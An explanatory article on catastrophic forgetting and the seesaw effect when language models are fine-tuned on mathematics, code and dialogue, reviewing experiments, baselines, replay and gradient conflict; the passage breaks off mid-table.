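# Catastrophic forgetting and the seesaw effect when language models are fine-tuned on different kinds of task

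## What fine-tuning changes and how a lost skill is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's large loss of an earlier skill when it trains on something else. In the seesaw effect, performance improves on one task but worsens on another because both tasks use the same network. Both problems matter to anyone building a general language model, since the model uses the same parameters to solve equations, write programs and hold conversations.

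A capability family is a group of related skills that researchers train and test together, such as mathematical reasoning, code or dialogue. Training sets usually cover several families. For instance, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on about 8.3 million examples: 3.5 million in mathematics, 3.2 million in code, 808,000 in science and 767,000 in conversation.

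### Parameters, loss and the training step

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that function, and a small model today has several billion of them. Pretraining sets their values using a vast body of general text. Fine-tuning starts from those values and shifts them using far less data, and neither stage sets aside separate blocks of parameters for skills such as mathematics and code.

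The loss is a single number for how badly the model does on a set of examples. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. A training step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, g, \qquad g = \nabla L(\theta)$$

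Here θ is the full set of parameters, L is the loss, g is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Wang, Liang and Peng (2025), in *Not All Parameters Are Created Equal*, used a fairly typical learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 64 examples. They trained with AdamW, a common algorithm that rescales each entry of the gradient before applying it, but the principle is the same.

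This rule contains no term for skills outside the batch. If the batch holds only programs, the step follows the direction that lowers the loss on programs, and any change in the model's skill at arithmetic is a side effect. That side effect may be helpful, harmless or harmful, depending in part on whether the gradients of the two tasks point in opposite directions.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

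Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. For a dataset D of prompts x and answers y, Wang and colleagues write the usual cross-entropy loss as the average of −log P(y | x). Written out token by token, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \; \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta\left(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}\right)$$

At each position in the answer, the model receives the prompt and the correct answer up to that point, and the loss depends on the probability it assigns to the correct next token. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, 0.6 adds about 0.51, and 0.01 adds about 4.6. The prompt's tokens add nothing. In this form of the loss, a 300-token solution contributes 300 terms and a one-line reply perhaps ten, so long answers weigh more in a mixed batch unless the developer corrects for it.

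Loss and test score don't always change together. Suppose later training lowers the probability of a correct token from 0.9 to 0.6. The loss on that token rises almost fivefold, but a model that always picks the most likely token still gives the same answer. Small drops in probability can also add up over a long solution until one wrong token spoils the result. Evidence about loss therefore needs to be interpreted separately from evidence about scores.

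In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program or another model scores them. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more probable and the lower-scoring ones less probable. The model therefore trains on text it wrote itself (on-policy data), whereas the answers it learns to copy in SFT usually come from people or other models.

### Mathematics, code and dialogue as training targets

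In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) write that reasoning and coding require detailed logic and work with symbols outside ordinary language, while dialogue requires versatility and the ability to understand what someone wants from a vaguely worded request.

The answers also differ in form. A worked solution in school mathematics is a few lines of digits, operators and short connecting phrases, and it can take many routes to the one correct number. A program has a strict syntax, so one missing bracket can break it, but an unlimited number of programs may do the same job. A conversational reply runs from a few words to several pages of prose, and there is no limit to the number of good replies. SFT treats all three the same way, rewarding the one answer in the dataset and penalising an equally good alternative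 token by token.

The families also need different amounts of data. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models of 7 to 33 billion parameters on increasing fractions of one dataset at a time. Dialogue ability appeared with roughly a thousand examples and improved slowly after that, while mathematical ability kept improving as the data grew. Coding ability changed irregularly in the two smaller models and rose steadily only in the largest, possibly because the code in the training data was of a different kind from the test problems.

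Four tests recur in the experiments on forgetting:

| Test | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Solve school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic | Share of final answers that match exactly |
| HumanEval | Write a short Python function from a description | Share of programs that pass a set of checks |
| MT-Bench | Answer open-ended questions over more than one turn | Grade from 1 to 10 by another language model |
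| LogiQA | Draw deductions from a short passage | Share of correct answers |

Scores for the same family can measure different things. HumanEval runs the program, while Wang and colleagues use CodeBLEU, which measures how closely a program resembles a reference solution. Under CodeBLEU, a working program loses marks if its style differs from the reference. Format can affect scores in any family. If fine-tuning on chat teaches a model to surround its code with friendly explanation, and the test accepts only bare code, the score may drop even though the model programs as well as before.

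### Forgetting and its baselines

Mixed training uses data from all tasks at once, shuffled together. Sequential training takes one task after another, without the earlier data unless the developer replays some of it. In a sequence, the forgetting of task A is the score on A after training on A, minus the score on A after the later training on B:

$$F_A = S_A(\text{after } A) - S_A(\text{after } B)$$

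A positive value means the skill declined. Wang and colleagues measured forgetting this way on GSM8K and on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with answers. They trained for five passes over one dataset, then five over the other without access to the first, and repeated the experiment in reverse order.

The subtraction is simple, but papers differ in what they subtract from. Some compare the final model with the pretrained model, some with a specialist (a separate copy trained on one task only), and some with the same model one stage earlier. An invented example shows how much this matters. A developer trains one copy of a model on mathematics alone, a second copy on dialogue, then mathematics, then code, and a third on a shuffled mixture of all three. The scores on a mathematics test are:

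| Model | Mathematics score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 20 |
| Specialist in mathematics | 60 |
| Second copy after dialogue and mathematics | 54 |
| Second copy after dialogue, mathematics and code | 46 |
| Third copy after mixed training | 50 |

At the end of its training, the second copy scores 26 points above the pretrained model, so this comparison shows no forgetting. It scores 8 points lower than it did just before the code stage, and that drop is the forgetting that the code stage caused. It also scores 14 points below the specialist, but it never had 6 of those points, because it learned mathematics less well after the dialogue stage. Comparing it with the specialist therefore combines skills it lost with skills it never acquired.

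Forgetting in this sense is undefined for the third copy, because its training has no point after mathematics and before code. Its mathematics score ends 10 points below the specialist's, and if its code or dialogue score is higher than the corresponding specialist's, that is a seesaw. If the second copy had been trained on mathematics first, the specialist and the model one stage earlier would have been the same model, given equal training. This is the case in any two-task experiment, which may be why forgetting and the seesaw effect are so easily confused.

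The right baseline depends on the question. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports changes from the pretrained model, which is the right comparison for measuring damage to abilities gained in pretraining. SFT on one task lowered scores on the other tasks by 5.1% on average, and RL raised them by 2.3%. Dong and colleagues compare models trained on a mixture with models trained on a single source, which is the right way to test whether the families interfere with each other.

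A forgetting ratio is hard to interpret when the baseline is unclear. *Parameter Importance is Not Static* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2026) defines the ratio as the drop from an "initial" score divided by that score, but doesn't specify which model the initial score comes from. It reports a ratio of 12.6% on GSM8K for a LLaMA-3 model after mixed training, which has no earlier stage. Together with the paper's main GSM8K results, the reported ratios imply an initial score of about 63 for four of the five training methods compared. If the ratios and the main results describe comparable runs, the reference was probably one fixed model, either the pretrained one or a specialist, and the 12.6% is not forgetting as the formula above defines it.

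The same paper reports that a Mistral model scored 26.3 on code after sequential training and 26.7 after mixed training, and it attributes the lower score to catastrophic forgetting. Mixed training is yet another baseline, and the gap is 0.4 points. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* attaches margins of 1.1 to 2.8 points to its pretrained model's scores on four tests. Those are different tests, but a gap of less than half a point is weak evidence of forgetting.

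Two smaller choices also change how large a loss looks. If the loss is reported as a percentage of the starting score, the same drop looks larger when that score is lower. The 8-point drop in the example is 15% of the starting score of 54. If only average scores are compared, a loss can be missed entirely, because the average can stay the same while the model starts failing some questions and answering others correctly. Only a question-by-question comparison shows these changes.

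### Where the two names come from

McCloskey and Cohen described "catastrophic interference" in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one until it answered them all, and then on the 17 that contain a two. After one round of training on the second set, the network could no longer answer the first set properly. It even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. In another experiment, the network easily learned two lists of paired associations when it trained on them together, but forgot the first list when it trained on them one after the other.

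French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999) credits this work and a 1990 paper by Ratcliff with bringing the problem to the field's attention. The variant "catastrophic forgetting" was in use by 1992, when it appeared in the title of French's *Semi-distributed representations and catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. "Catastrophic" marked a contrast with people, who usually forget gradually. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still describes the problem in much the same way, but papers on language models now apply "catastrophic" to losses of almost any size.

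*Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, a workshop summary from 1993, describes work by Hetherington that measured forgetting by "savings", meaning how much less training a network needs to relearn old material than it needed to learn it originally. A network can fail every old question and still show large savings. The later literature mostly dropped this measure. Hetherington also proposed first training a network on a large body of similar items to avoid interference. Every language model now gets such training, but on a far larger scale than anyone had in mind then, so the results from 1989 do not carry over directly.

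The term "seesaw phenomenon" comes from recommender systems. Tang, Liu and colleagues introduced it in September 2020, in *Progressive Layered Extraction (PLE)*, to describe something they had observed in the video recommendations of the Chinese company Tencent. Their model had to predict how much of a video a user would watch and whether the user would watch past a set threshold. They tried several ways of sharing parameters between the two predictions. One design improved the threshold prediction and worsened the other, and another did roughly the reverse. The best existing design beat the single-task models on both, but on one of them by only 0.0001. They defined the seesaw phenomenon as the inability of jointly trained tasks to all improve at once over the corresponding single-task models.

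Papers on language models cite different sources for the seesaw effect. *Customizable Combination of Parameter-Efficient Modules for Multi-Task Learning* (2023) cites Tang and colleagues among others, while Wang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues cite *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* by Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020). Yu and colleagues studied image recognition and simulated robot arms, and did not use the word "seesaw". They wrote of "conflicting gradients" and attributed poor joint training to a "tragic triad" of conditions.

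The misattribution matters because the two papers describe different things. The Tencent team named a pattern in test scores, which can be observed without computing a gradient, while Yu and colleagues proposed a cause for poor results. Lin and colleagues connect the two when they write that conflicting gradients lead to the seesaw phenomenon, a causal claim that needs evidence beyond the scores.

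## What happens when mathematics, code and dialogue are trained together or in turn

Dong and colleagues published the founding experiment on this question in October 2023. They fine-tuned LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on three datasets: 110,142 worked solutions to about 7,500 school mathematics problems, 20,022 programming tasks with answers (Code Alpaca), and 86,060 samples of people's conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots (ShareGPT). Each run made three passes over its data.

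Besides training a specialist on each dataset, they combined the datasets in four ways. Mixed training used everything at once. Sequential training took code, then mathematics, then dialogue, which came last because they considered it the most important for a model that serves people. A third method trained on code and mathematics together and then on dialogue. The fourth did the same but replayed 1/256 of the code and mathematics data during the dialogue stage. The 7-billion model scored as follows:

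| Training data | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 49.10 | 6.71 | 2.53 |
| Code only | 4.51 | 18.40 | 4.30 |
| Dialogue only | 11.10 | 10.42 | 5.88 |
| All three, mixed | 47.53 | 14.63 | 5.76 |
| Code, then mathematics, then dialogue | 31.39 | 15.85 | 5.72 |
| Code with mathematics, then dialogue | 32.60 | 15.24 | 6.02 |
| Code with mathematics, then dialogue with 1/256 replay | 41.92 | 17.68 | 6.08 |

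The mixed model scored below the specialist on each of the three tests, though only slightly in mathematics and dialogue. No skill gained from the mixing, so strictly speaking this is not a seesaw effect. Sequential training had about the same effect on dialogue, but it left the GSM8K mathematics score 17.7 points below the specialist's.

Forgetting probably accounts for nearly all of those 17.7 points, though some could be skill that the model never acquired. When Dong and colleagues put mathematics last, after both other datasets, the model reached 48.21, so earlier training on code and dialogue lowered its score by less than a point. Measured against the model trained only on dialogue, which scores 11.10 on GSM8K, the sequential model kept a little over half of what mathematics training had added.

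The code results need more caution. HumanEval has 164 problems, so each is worth 0.6 points. The code specialist solved 30, the sequential model 26 and the mixed model 24, a difference of only two problems between sequential and mixed training. On MBPP, a set of about 1,000 simple Python problems, the mixed model did better than the sequential one, scoring 19.4 against 15.8, while the specialist scored 21.6. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the paper contains two conflicting sets of HumanEval results. In one, the mixed model beats the code specialist by 2.4 points, and in the other it trails by 1.3.

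### Larger models forget less but mix less well

Sequential training did less damage to mathematics as the models grew:

| Model | GSM8K, mathematics only | GSM8K, trained in sequence | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 49.10 | 31.39 | 36% |
| 13 billion | 51.40 | 39.12 | 24% |
| 33 billion | 57.91 | 47.27 | 18% |

Mixed training showed the opposite trend, lowering the dialogue score by 0.12 MT-Bench points in the smallest model, 0.40 in the middle one and 0.56 in the largest. After mixed training, the largest model also solved 13 fewer HumanEval problems than the code specialist did, a gap less likely to be due to chance than a gap of two.

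Three sizes of one model family are limited evidence. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting worsened as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters. The two findings may be compatible, since the size ranges barely overlap and a very small model may have little skill to lose.

### The amount of data matters more than the ratio

Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison between specialists and mixed training with 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256 of each dataset. The smallest fraction held 430 examples of mathematics, 78 of code and 336 of dialogue. For the 7-billion model, mixing helped when data was scarce and hurt when it was plentiful:

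| Fraction of each dataset | GSM8K, specialist | GSM8K, mixed | MT-Bench, specialist | MT-Bench, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 12.70 | 14.78 | 4.00 | 4.11 |
| 1/64 | 22.71 | 25.77 | 5.11 | 5.27 |
| 1/16 | 35.90 | 32.97 | 5.61 | 5.22 |
| 1/4 | 43.37 | 41.98 | 5.85 | 5.48 |
| All | 49.10 | 47.53 | 5.88 | 5.76 |

Mixing at the smallest fraction of the data helped the 33-billion-parameter model more, raising its GSM8K score from 29.21 to 36.54. The crossover also appeared in a separate experiment with factual questions, name recognition and translation. In German-to-English translation, for example, the mixed model scored 46 and the specialist 50 when trained on all the data. With an eighth of the data, the mixed model scored 45 and the specialist 41.

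Dong and colleagues suggest that different sources help each other when data is scarce and act as noise when there is enough. But some of the mixed model's advantage when data is scarce may simply come from longer training. At the smallest fraction, it trained on 844 examples in total, about twice as many as the mathematics specialist and eleven times as many as the code specialist.

They then tested whether the losses at full size came from the amount of other data or from its share in the mixture. They kept all the code and mathematics data and cut the dialogue data in steps to 1/256. GSM8K stayed between 47.2 and 48.5, while MT-Bench fell from 5.76 to 4.69. When they kept all the dialogue data and cut the code and mathematics instead, MT-Bench stayed between 5.76 and 5.84, while GSM8K fell from 47.53 to 16.52. Mathematics and dialogue scores each depended on the amount of their own data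 and changed little with the ratio, though HumanEval scores fluctuated more.

This result counts against the idea that dialogue and mathematics strongly interfere when a model learns them together. If training on dialogue made the model much worse at mathematics, removing 99.6% of the dialogue data should have raised its GSM8K score by more than one point.

*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) seems to contradict the finding on ratio. In mixtures of code and ordinary-language instructions, a higher share of code generally improved results, and mathematics tasks were the most sensitive to the ratio. But if the total size of the mixture stayed the same, a higher share also meant more code, so the experiment would not separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of the amount.

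A further test by Dong and colleagues suggests that part of the conflict arises within each kind of task. More than a quarter of ShareGPT consists of conversations about code or mathematics. They used an automatic tagger to find and remove these conversations, then repeated the mixed training. The GSM8K score rose from 47.53 to 49.05, almost exactly the mathematics specialist's score, and the model solved 29 HumanEval problems instead of 24. The MT-Bench score barely changed, at 5.80. The apparent conflict between mathematics and dialogue may therefore be largely between two styles of mathematics, one from the training set of worked solutions and one from chatbots. The differences are small, so this evidence is only suggestive.

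### The order of training

Dong and colleagues tried all six possible orders on the 7-billion model:

| Order | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, mathematics, dialogue | 31.39 | 15.85 | 5.72 |
| Mathematics, code, dialogue | 29.71 | 15.85 | 5.65 |
| Code, dialogue, mathematics | 48.21 | 9.75 | 4.70 |
| Dialogue, code, mathematics | 48.21 | 7.90 | 4.59 |
| Dialogue, mathematics, code | 37.60 | 15.85 | 3.79 |
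| Mathematics, dialogue, code | 26.45 | 16.46 | 3.68 |

The skill trained last does well in every row. The mathematics score is higher after a single later stage of code than after a single later stage of dialogue (37.60 against 31.39). However, the dialogue dataset is four times as large as the code dataset, so the model trains for many more steps without seeing mathematics. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the size of the later dataset and how much from its content.

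Code performance drops most when the model trains on mathematics last. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between code and dialogue data, which they say worsens forgetting when the model trains on both before mathematics. A simpler explanation is that mathematics training lowers code performance whatever came before it, as the HumanEval score of 6.71 for the model trained only on mathematics suggests, and that a later dialogue stage restores it because ShareGPT contains programs.

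The order-swap test that Wang and colleagues published in August 2025 is cleaner because both tasks got the same number of passes. LLaMA-2-7B's GSM8K score fell by 24.5 points after training on Alpaca, and its Alpaca score fell by 16.7 points after training on GSM8K. Both scores are on a scale from 0 to 100, and both drops are averages of three runs. Mathematics appears to be more easily forgotten, although a point on one test may not be equivalent to a point on the other.

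Mathematics training added 20.2 points when it came after Alpaca training, less than Alpaca training removed in the opposite order. If mathematics training reached a similar score in both orders, Alpaca training erased its entire benefit, whereas about half remained after the dialogue stage in the 2023 experiment. Wang and colleagues made five passes over each dataset instead of three, which probably worsened the forgetting. The mathematics in ShareGPT may also have acted as accidental replay in the earlier experiment.

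Order matters a great deal for safety training. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) paired three datasets on science and common sense with three on safety and bias, and trained LLaMA-2-7B on each pair in both orders. Each dataset had 2,261 examples, and each training stage ran for 100 steps. In all nine pairs, the model forgot more of what it learned first when that was safety. The average loss was 17.9 points for safety and 3.8 for the other skills.

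The size of the loss varied widely between pairs. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering, fell by 43 points after training on school science, but science fell by only 1 point after training on BBQ. On SaFeRDialogues, which tests how a model responds to feedback about unsafe remarks, the loss never exceeded 4.4 points. Losses also differed between groups of people. After training on one common-sense dataset, the model's ability to judge whether statements were toxic fell 10 points more for statements about Muslims than for the test as a whole.

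The imbalance may arise because pretraining already teaches the model a good deal of science and common sense, while a bias test requires a narrow behaviour that the model learns only in fine-tuning. Ung and colleagues propose another explanation based on curvature, which a later section covers.

The order of training also matters in reinforcement learning. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and chat in both orders, with two passes over each. Training on mathematics after chat sharply lowered the chat score, while training on chat after mathematics harmed mathematics performance less.

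They also found that training on one skill can limit how well the model learns the next. Chat training after mathematics left the model 9.6 points short of the chat specialist, while mathematics training after chat left it only 1.3 points short of the mathematics specialist. Cai and colleagues link this to entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Mathematics training lowers entropy, so during later chat training the model produces a narrower range of replies to select from.

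### How little replay is enough

Dong and colleagues' fourth method added 430 mathematics examples and 78 code examples to the 86,060 dialogue examples of the last stage. These additions made up only 0.6% of the data, but the GSM8K score rose from 32.60 to 41.92, closing more than half the gap to the mathematics specialist. In the 33-billion-parameter model, the same share closed almost 90% of the gap. Dialogue performance did not decline, and three different random samples of the replayed data gave nearly the same scores.

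Larger shares of replay bring out the seesaw in its plainest form, because the datasets and their order stay the same and only the replayed share changes. These are the results for the 7-billion model:

| Share of code and mathematics replayed | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.60 | 15.24 | 6.02 |
| 1/256 | 41.92 | 17.68 | 6.08 |
| 1/64 | 42.53 | 15.85 | 6.01 |
| 1/16 | 43.30 | 15.24 | 5.78 |
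| 1/4 | 48.37 | 13.41 | 5.69 |
| All | 45.79 | 14.02 | 5.63 |

As the proportion of mathematics and code data replayed rises from 1/256 to 1/4, mathematics gains 6.5 points and dialogue loses 0.39. Dong and colleagues describe an inverse trend between specialised and general skills, but code does not fit it. The number of HumanEval problems solved falls from 29 to 22, even though the model is trained on more code. Mathematics examples outnumber code examples by more than five to one in the replayed data, so the mathematics training may be lowering the code score too. The 13-billion-parameter model shows no clear trend in code.

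Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured the effect of replay on general knowledge instead of a specific skill. They fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, mixed in between 0 and 5% of pretraining data, and fitted a formula to the loss on pretraining text:

$$L_{\text{pt}} = L_{\text{pt}}^{0} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

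L⁰ is the loss before fine-tuning, D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters and p is the share of pretraining data in the mixture. A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of fine-tuning data and shrinks with model size. Because p appears only as a multiplier of N, replaying pretraining data reduces forgetting in the same way as using a larger model.

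How much replay helps depends heavily on the new data. With the fitted constants, a 1% share of pretraining data divides the middle term of the formula by about 28 for a mathematics dataset, by 5 for code from GitHub and by 2 for Wikipedia. Bethune and colleagues also found that text unlike the pretraining data causes the most forgetting, so replay helps most with the data that causes the most forgetting. But they measured only loss, not test scores.

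Other experiments find that small shares are enough, but "small" covers a wide range:

- Reynolds (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training*, trained the 250-million-parameter model Flan-T5-Base on simple equations. Its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 81.0% to 16.5%. Guessing among the three possible labels would give about 33%, so the model had probably often stopped giving valid labels at all. When 6.2% of the data came from the sentence task, accuracy was 83.8%, and mathematics scored 11.7% instead of 12.0%. That share still amounts to about 26,000 examples per pass, and Reynolds ran each experiment once.
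- Ung and colleagues brought safety almost back to its original level with a third stage of training on 5% of the safety data, or about 113 examples. Whether such a quick recovery means that the skill was there all along is a question for a later section.
- Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Their own replay method worked best when it began with a replay ratio of 0.10 to 0.20, and storing more than 2,048 old examples brought little further gain.

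The benefit of replay also depends on how much training comes after a skill is learned. In a sequence of three tasks, Lu and colleagues found that replay at fixed intervals raised Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score by only 0.4 points. In a sequence of 11 tasks, it raised the score from 54.0 to 70.6. Five of the tasks after GSM8K were sets of harder mathematics problems, so even training on related tasks can damage a skill if there is enough of it.

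The replayed data need not be the original data. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that approximate replay cut forgetting by a factor of about three in LoRA training without harming the new task. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a model with 2 million parameters learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and addition modulo 1,000 in turn. Replaying examples the model had generated itself eliminated forgetting, though these tasks are far simpler than conversation.

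Replaying old data during fine-tuning can even improve the new skill. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, mixed general web text into the fine-tuning of 150-million-parameter models that had little data for the new task. In the best case, this lowered the loss on the new task as much as training on 1.87 times as much task data would have, but for code the multiple was only 1.09. In Llama 3.1 8B, replay improved web navigation by 4.5% and answers in Basque by 2%. The benefit shrank or vanished when pretraining had already included much of the new data. A model with few examples of a new skill can therefore gain from old data that has little to do with that skill, which we would not expect if skills simply competed for the same parameters.

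When a model first sees the data also matters. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), models of 135 million parameters kept the skills from post-training better during later fine-tuning if pretraining had included some of the post-training data. Unlike replay, this approach adds the extra examples before the main training on the skill.

### Why sequential training sometimes beats mixing

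Wang and colleagues report both a gain and a loss from training in stages. In their main comparison, on five datasets and four base models, it scored slightly higher than mixed training. LLaMA-2-7B averaged 6.58 out of 10 with mixed training and 6.70 or 6.75 with staged training, depending on how they grouped the tasks into stages. But in a test that swapped the training order, training in turn lowered the mathematics score by 24.5 points.

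The staged method probably involves more than training on one task after another. Wang and colleagues also included it in the order-swap test, where it lost 16.2 and 12.3 points, compared with 24.5 and 16.7 for ordinary fine-tuning in the same two-step sequence. Replay cannot explain the difference, because no model had access to the first task's data in the second stage. Wang and colleagues credit the separation of updates in time, but ordinary fine-tuning in this test also trained on the tasks one after the other.

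Other developers often use "multi-stage" for recipes that reuse old data in later stages. The first stage of SFT in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) covers general conversation, mathematics, science and code. The second adds new material for reasoning, tool use and software engineering, and includes the general data again. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a single mixed stage. The recipe in *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) adds new skills to a finished model while replaying text that model generated and part of its original post-training data. None of these recipes is sequential in the same sense as the experiments that show severe forgetting.

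Whether sequential or mixed training looks better can also depend on which skills are tested. In Dong and colleagues' experiments with the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model, sequential training scored higher than mixed training on code (24.8 against 18.9 on HumanEval) and dialogue (6.73 against 6.07 on MT-Bench), but much lower on mathematics (47.27 against 56.69 on GSM8K). Sequential training will usually look better if the skill that matters most to the developer is trained last.

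In *CLASS-IT* (2025), very small models did consistently better after training on conversations and question answering in turn than after training on a mixture of the two, and the order mattered less. But the overall comparison included evaluations that fine-tuned the models again. Those evaluations measure how good a starting point each model was, and give little evidence of how much of the first skill it kept.

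The length and learning rate of the later stages also affect how much the model forgets. Ung and colleagues found that a higher learning rate for the second task caused more forgetting of the first. A short last stage with a low learning rate may therefore do little harm, while five passes over a new dataset can undo most of the earlier training.

Some of the favourable results for training in turn come from reinforcement learning, which tends to damage other skills less than SFT does. In *Falcon-H1R* (2026), training on mathematics and then code gave the best average on the main reasoning tests, but by a modest margin. The developers still chose to train on mathematics alone, because adding the code stage lowered the average on a broader set of tests. In *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), training on mathematics alone lowered the scores on code, and a later stage on all the subjects together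 restored them. The full sequence also beat a version without the mathematics stage, so training in turn helped here, although the sequence ended with mixed training.

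## Gradients that pull in opposite directions

A common explanation for these losses is that the gradients of different tasks conflict. If a training step that improves a model's mathematics moves the parameters in a direction that makes it worse at coding, each task undoes part of the other's progress. Several teams have measured these gradients directly.

### How a step on one task changes the loss on another

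Suppose a model takes one training step on task A, so its parameters go from θ to θ − ηg_A. If the step is small, task B's loss changes by approximately

$$L_B(\theta - \eta\, g_A) - L_B(\theta) \approx -\eta\,(g_A \cdot g_B)$$

The dot stands for the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradients. If it is positive, the step on A also lowers B's loss, and if it is negative, the step raises B's loss, which is called gradient conflict. This is a first-order approximation because it treats B's gradient as constant during the step.

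Dividing the inner product of two gradients by the product of their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (orthogonal, or at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). Its sign shows whether the tasks help or harm each other, but how much they do so also depends on the gradients' lengths.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients for tasks A and B are g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (−2, 2). Their inner product is 3 × (−2) + 1 × 2 = −4, and their cosine is −0.45. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on A lowers A's loss by about 1.0 and raises B's by about 0.4.

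If the model instead trains on both tasks at once and follows the sum of the gradients, (1, 3), A's loss falls by about 0.6 and B's by about 0.4. The gradients conflict as much as before, but both tasks improve, though more slowly than each would alone. Lin and colleagues' claim that conflict leads to the seesaw effect is therefore true of a step on one task, but not necessarily of mixed training.

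A joint step does harm B if A's gradient is much longer than B's. By the same rule, B's loss rises when the cosine is negative and its absolute value times the length of g_A exceeds the length of g_B. In the example, A's gradient must be more than 2.24 times as long as B's. If the developer multiplies A's loss by three, g_A becomes (9, 3), the sum becomes (7, 5), and B's loss rises by about 0.4.

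### Gradient surgery and the conditions for real harm

Yu and colleagues proposed removing the conflict from mixed training directly. Their method of gradient surgery, PCGrad, compares the tasks' gradients at every step. If the inner product of two gradients is negative, it subtracts from each one the part that opposes the other:

$$g_A' = g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_B \rVert^2}\, g_B$$

If the inner product is zero or positive, both gradients stay as they are. In the example, (3, 1) becomes (2, 2), which is at right angles to (−2, 2), so a step along it has no first-order effect on B. The gradient of B becomes (−0.8, 2.4) in the same way, and the model follows the sum of the two new gradients. For a learning rate of 0.1, the first-order rule predicts these changes:

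| Step | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| A and B | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| A and B, with surgery | −0.8 | −0.64 |
| A counted three times, and B | −2.6 | +0.4 |
| A counted three times, and B, with surgery | −2.4 | −0.64 |

When the two tasks' gradients are similar in length, gradient surgery helps partly by making the step longer, which a higher learning rate would also do. When task A's gradient is much longer than task B's, surgery lets B improve instead of getting worse, though A improves slightly less.

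Yu and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients are harmful when they also differ greatly in length and the curvature is high, a combination they call the "tragic triad". They don't consider conflict harmful in itself, because the average of the gradients is still the right direction for lowering the total loss. But when curvature is high, the first-order rule overestimates the improvement in the dominant task and underestimates the damage to the other.

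They also proved a theorem for two tasks. A surgery step reaches a lower total loss than an ordinary step if the curvature is high enough, the learning rate is large enough, and the cosine is no higher than −Φ, where

$$\Phi = \frac{2\,\lVert g_A \rVert\,\lVert g_B \rVert}{\lVert g_A \rVert^2 + \lVert g_B \rVert^2}$$

Φ equals 1 when the gradients have the same length and approaches 0 as the lengths diverge. In the example, Φ is 0.99 and the cosine is only −0.45, so the theorem does not apply. For it to apply at this cosine, one gradient would have to be at least 4.2 times as long as the other. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so surgery may still help when they do not hold.

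Real training steps weaken the guarantee further. *MCPDisCo* (2026), which applies the projection to agents that use external tools, notes that the projection does not ensure steady improvement, because steps have finite size and gradients come from small samples. Later gradients may also conflict again. Gradient surgery needs the gradients of both tasks at the same time, so it can't protect an earlier skill in sequential training unless the developer keeps some of the old data. It also needs a task label for each example, as *GRADIENTSPACE* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) points out, and many instruction datasets have none.

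### The main test on language models

In August 2026, Zhu, Jin and colleagues published the fullest test of this explanation, *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*. They trained a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on mathematics, science, logic and code. In SFT, the model learned to reproduce worked solutions from teacher models. In RL, it generated 16 answers to each prompt, and each answer received a reward. Both methods used LoRA.

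The tests were MATH500 (competition mathematics), six science subjects from the exam collection MMLU, Knights and Knaves (puzzles about who is lying) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). This is how the model scored after mixed training and after multi-stage training, which took one task at a time:

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Code |
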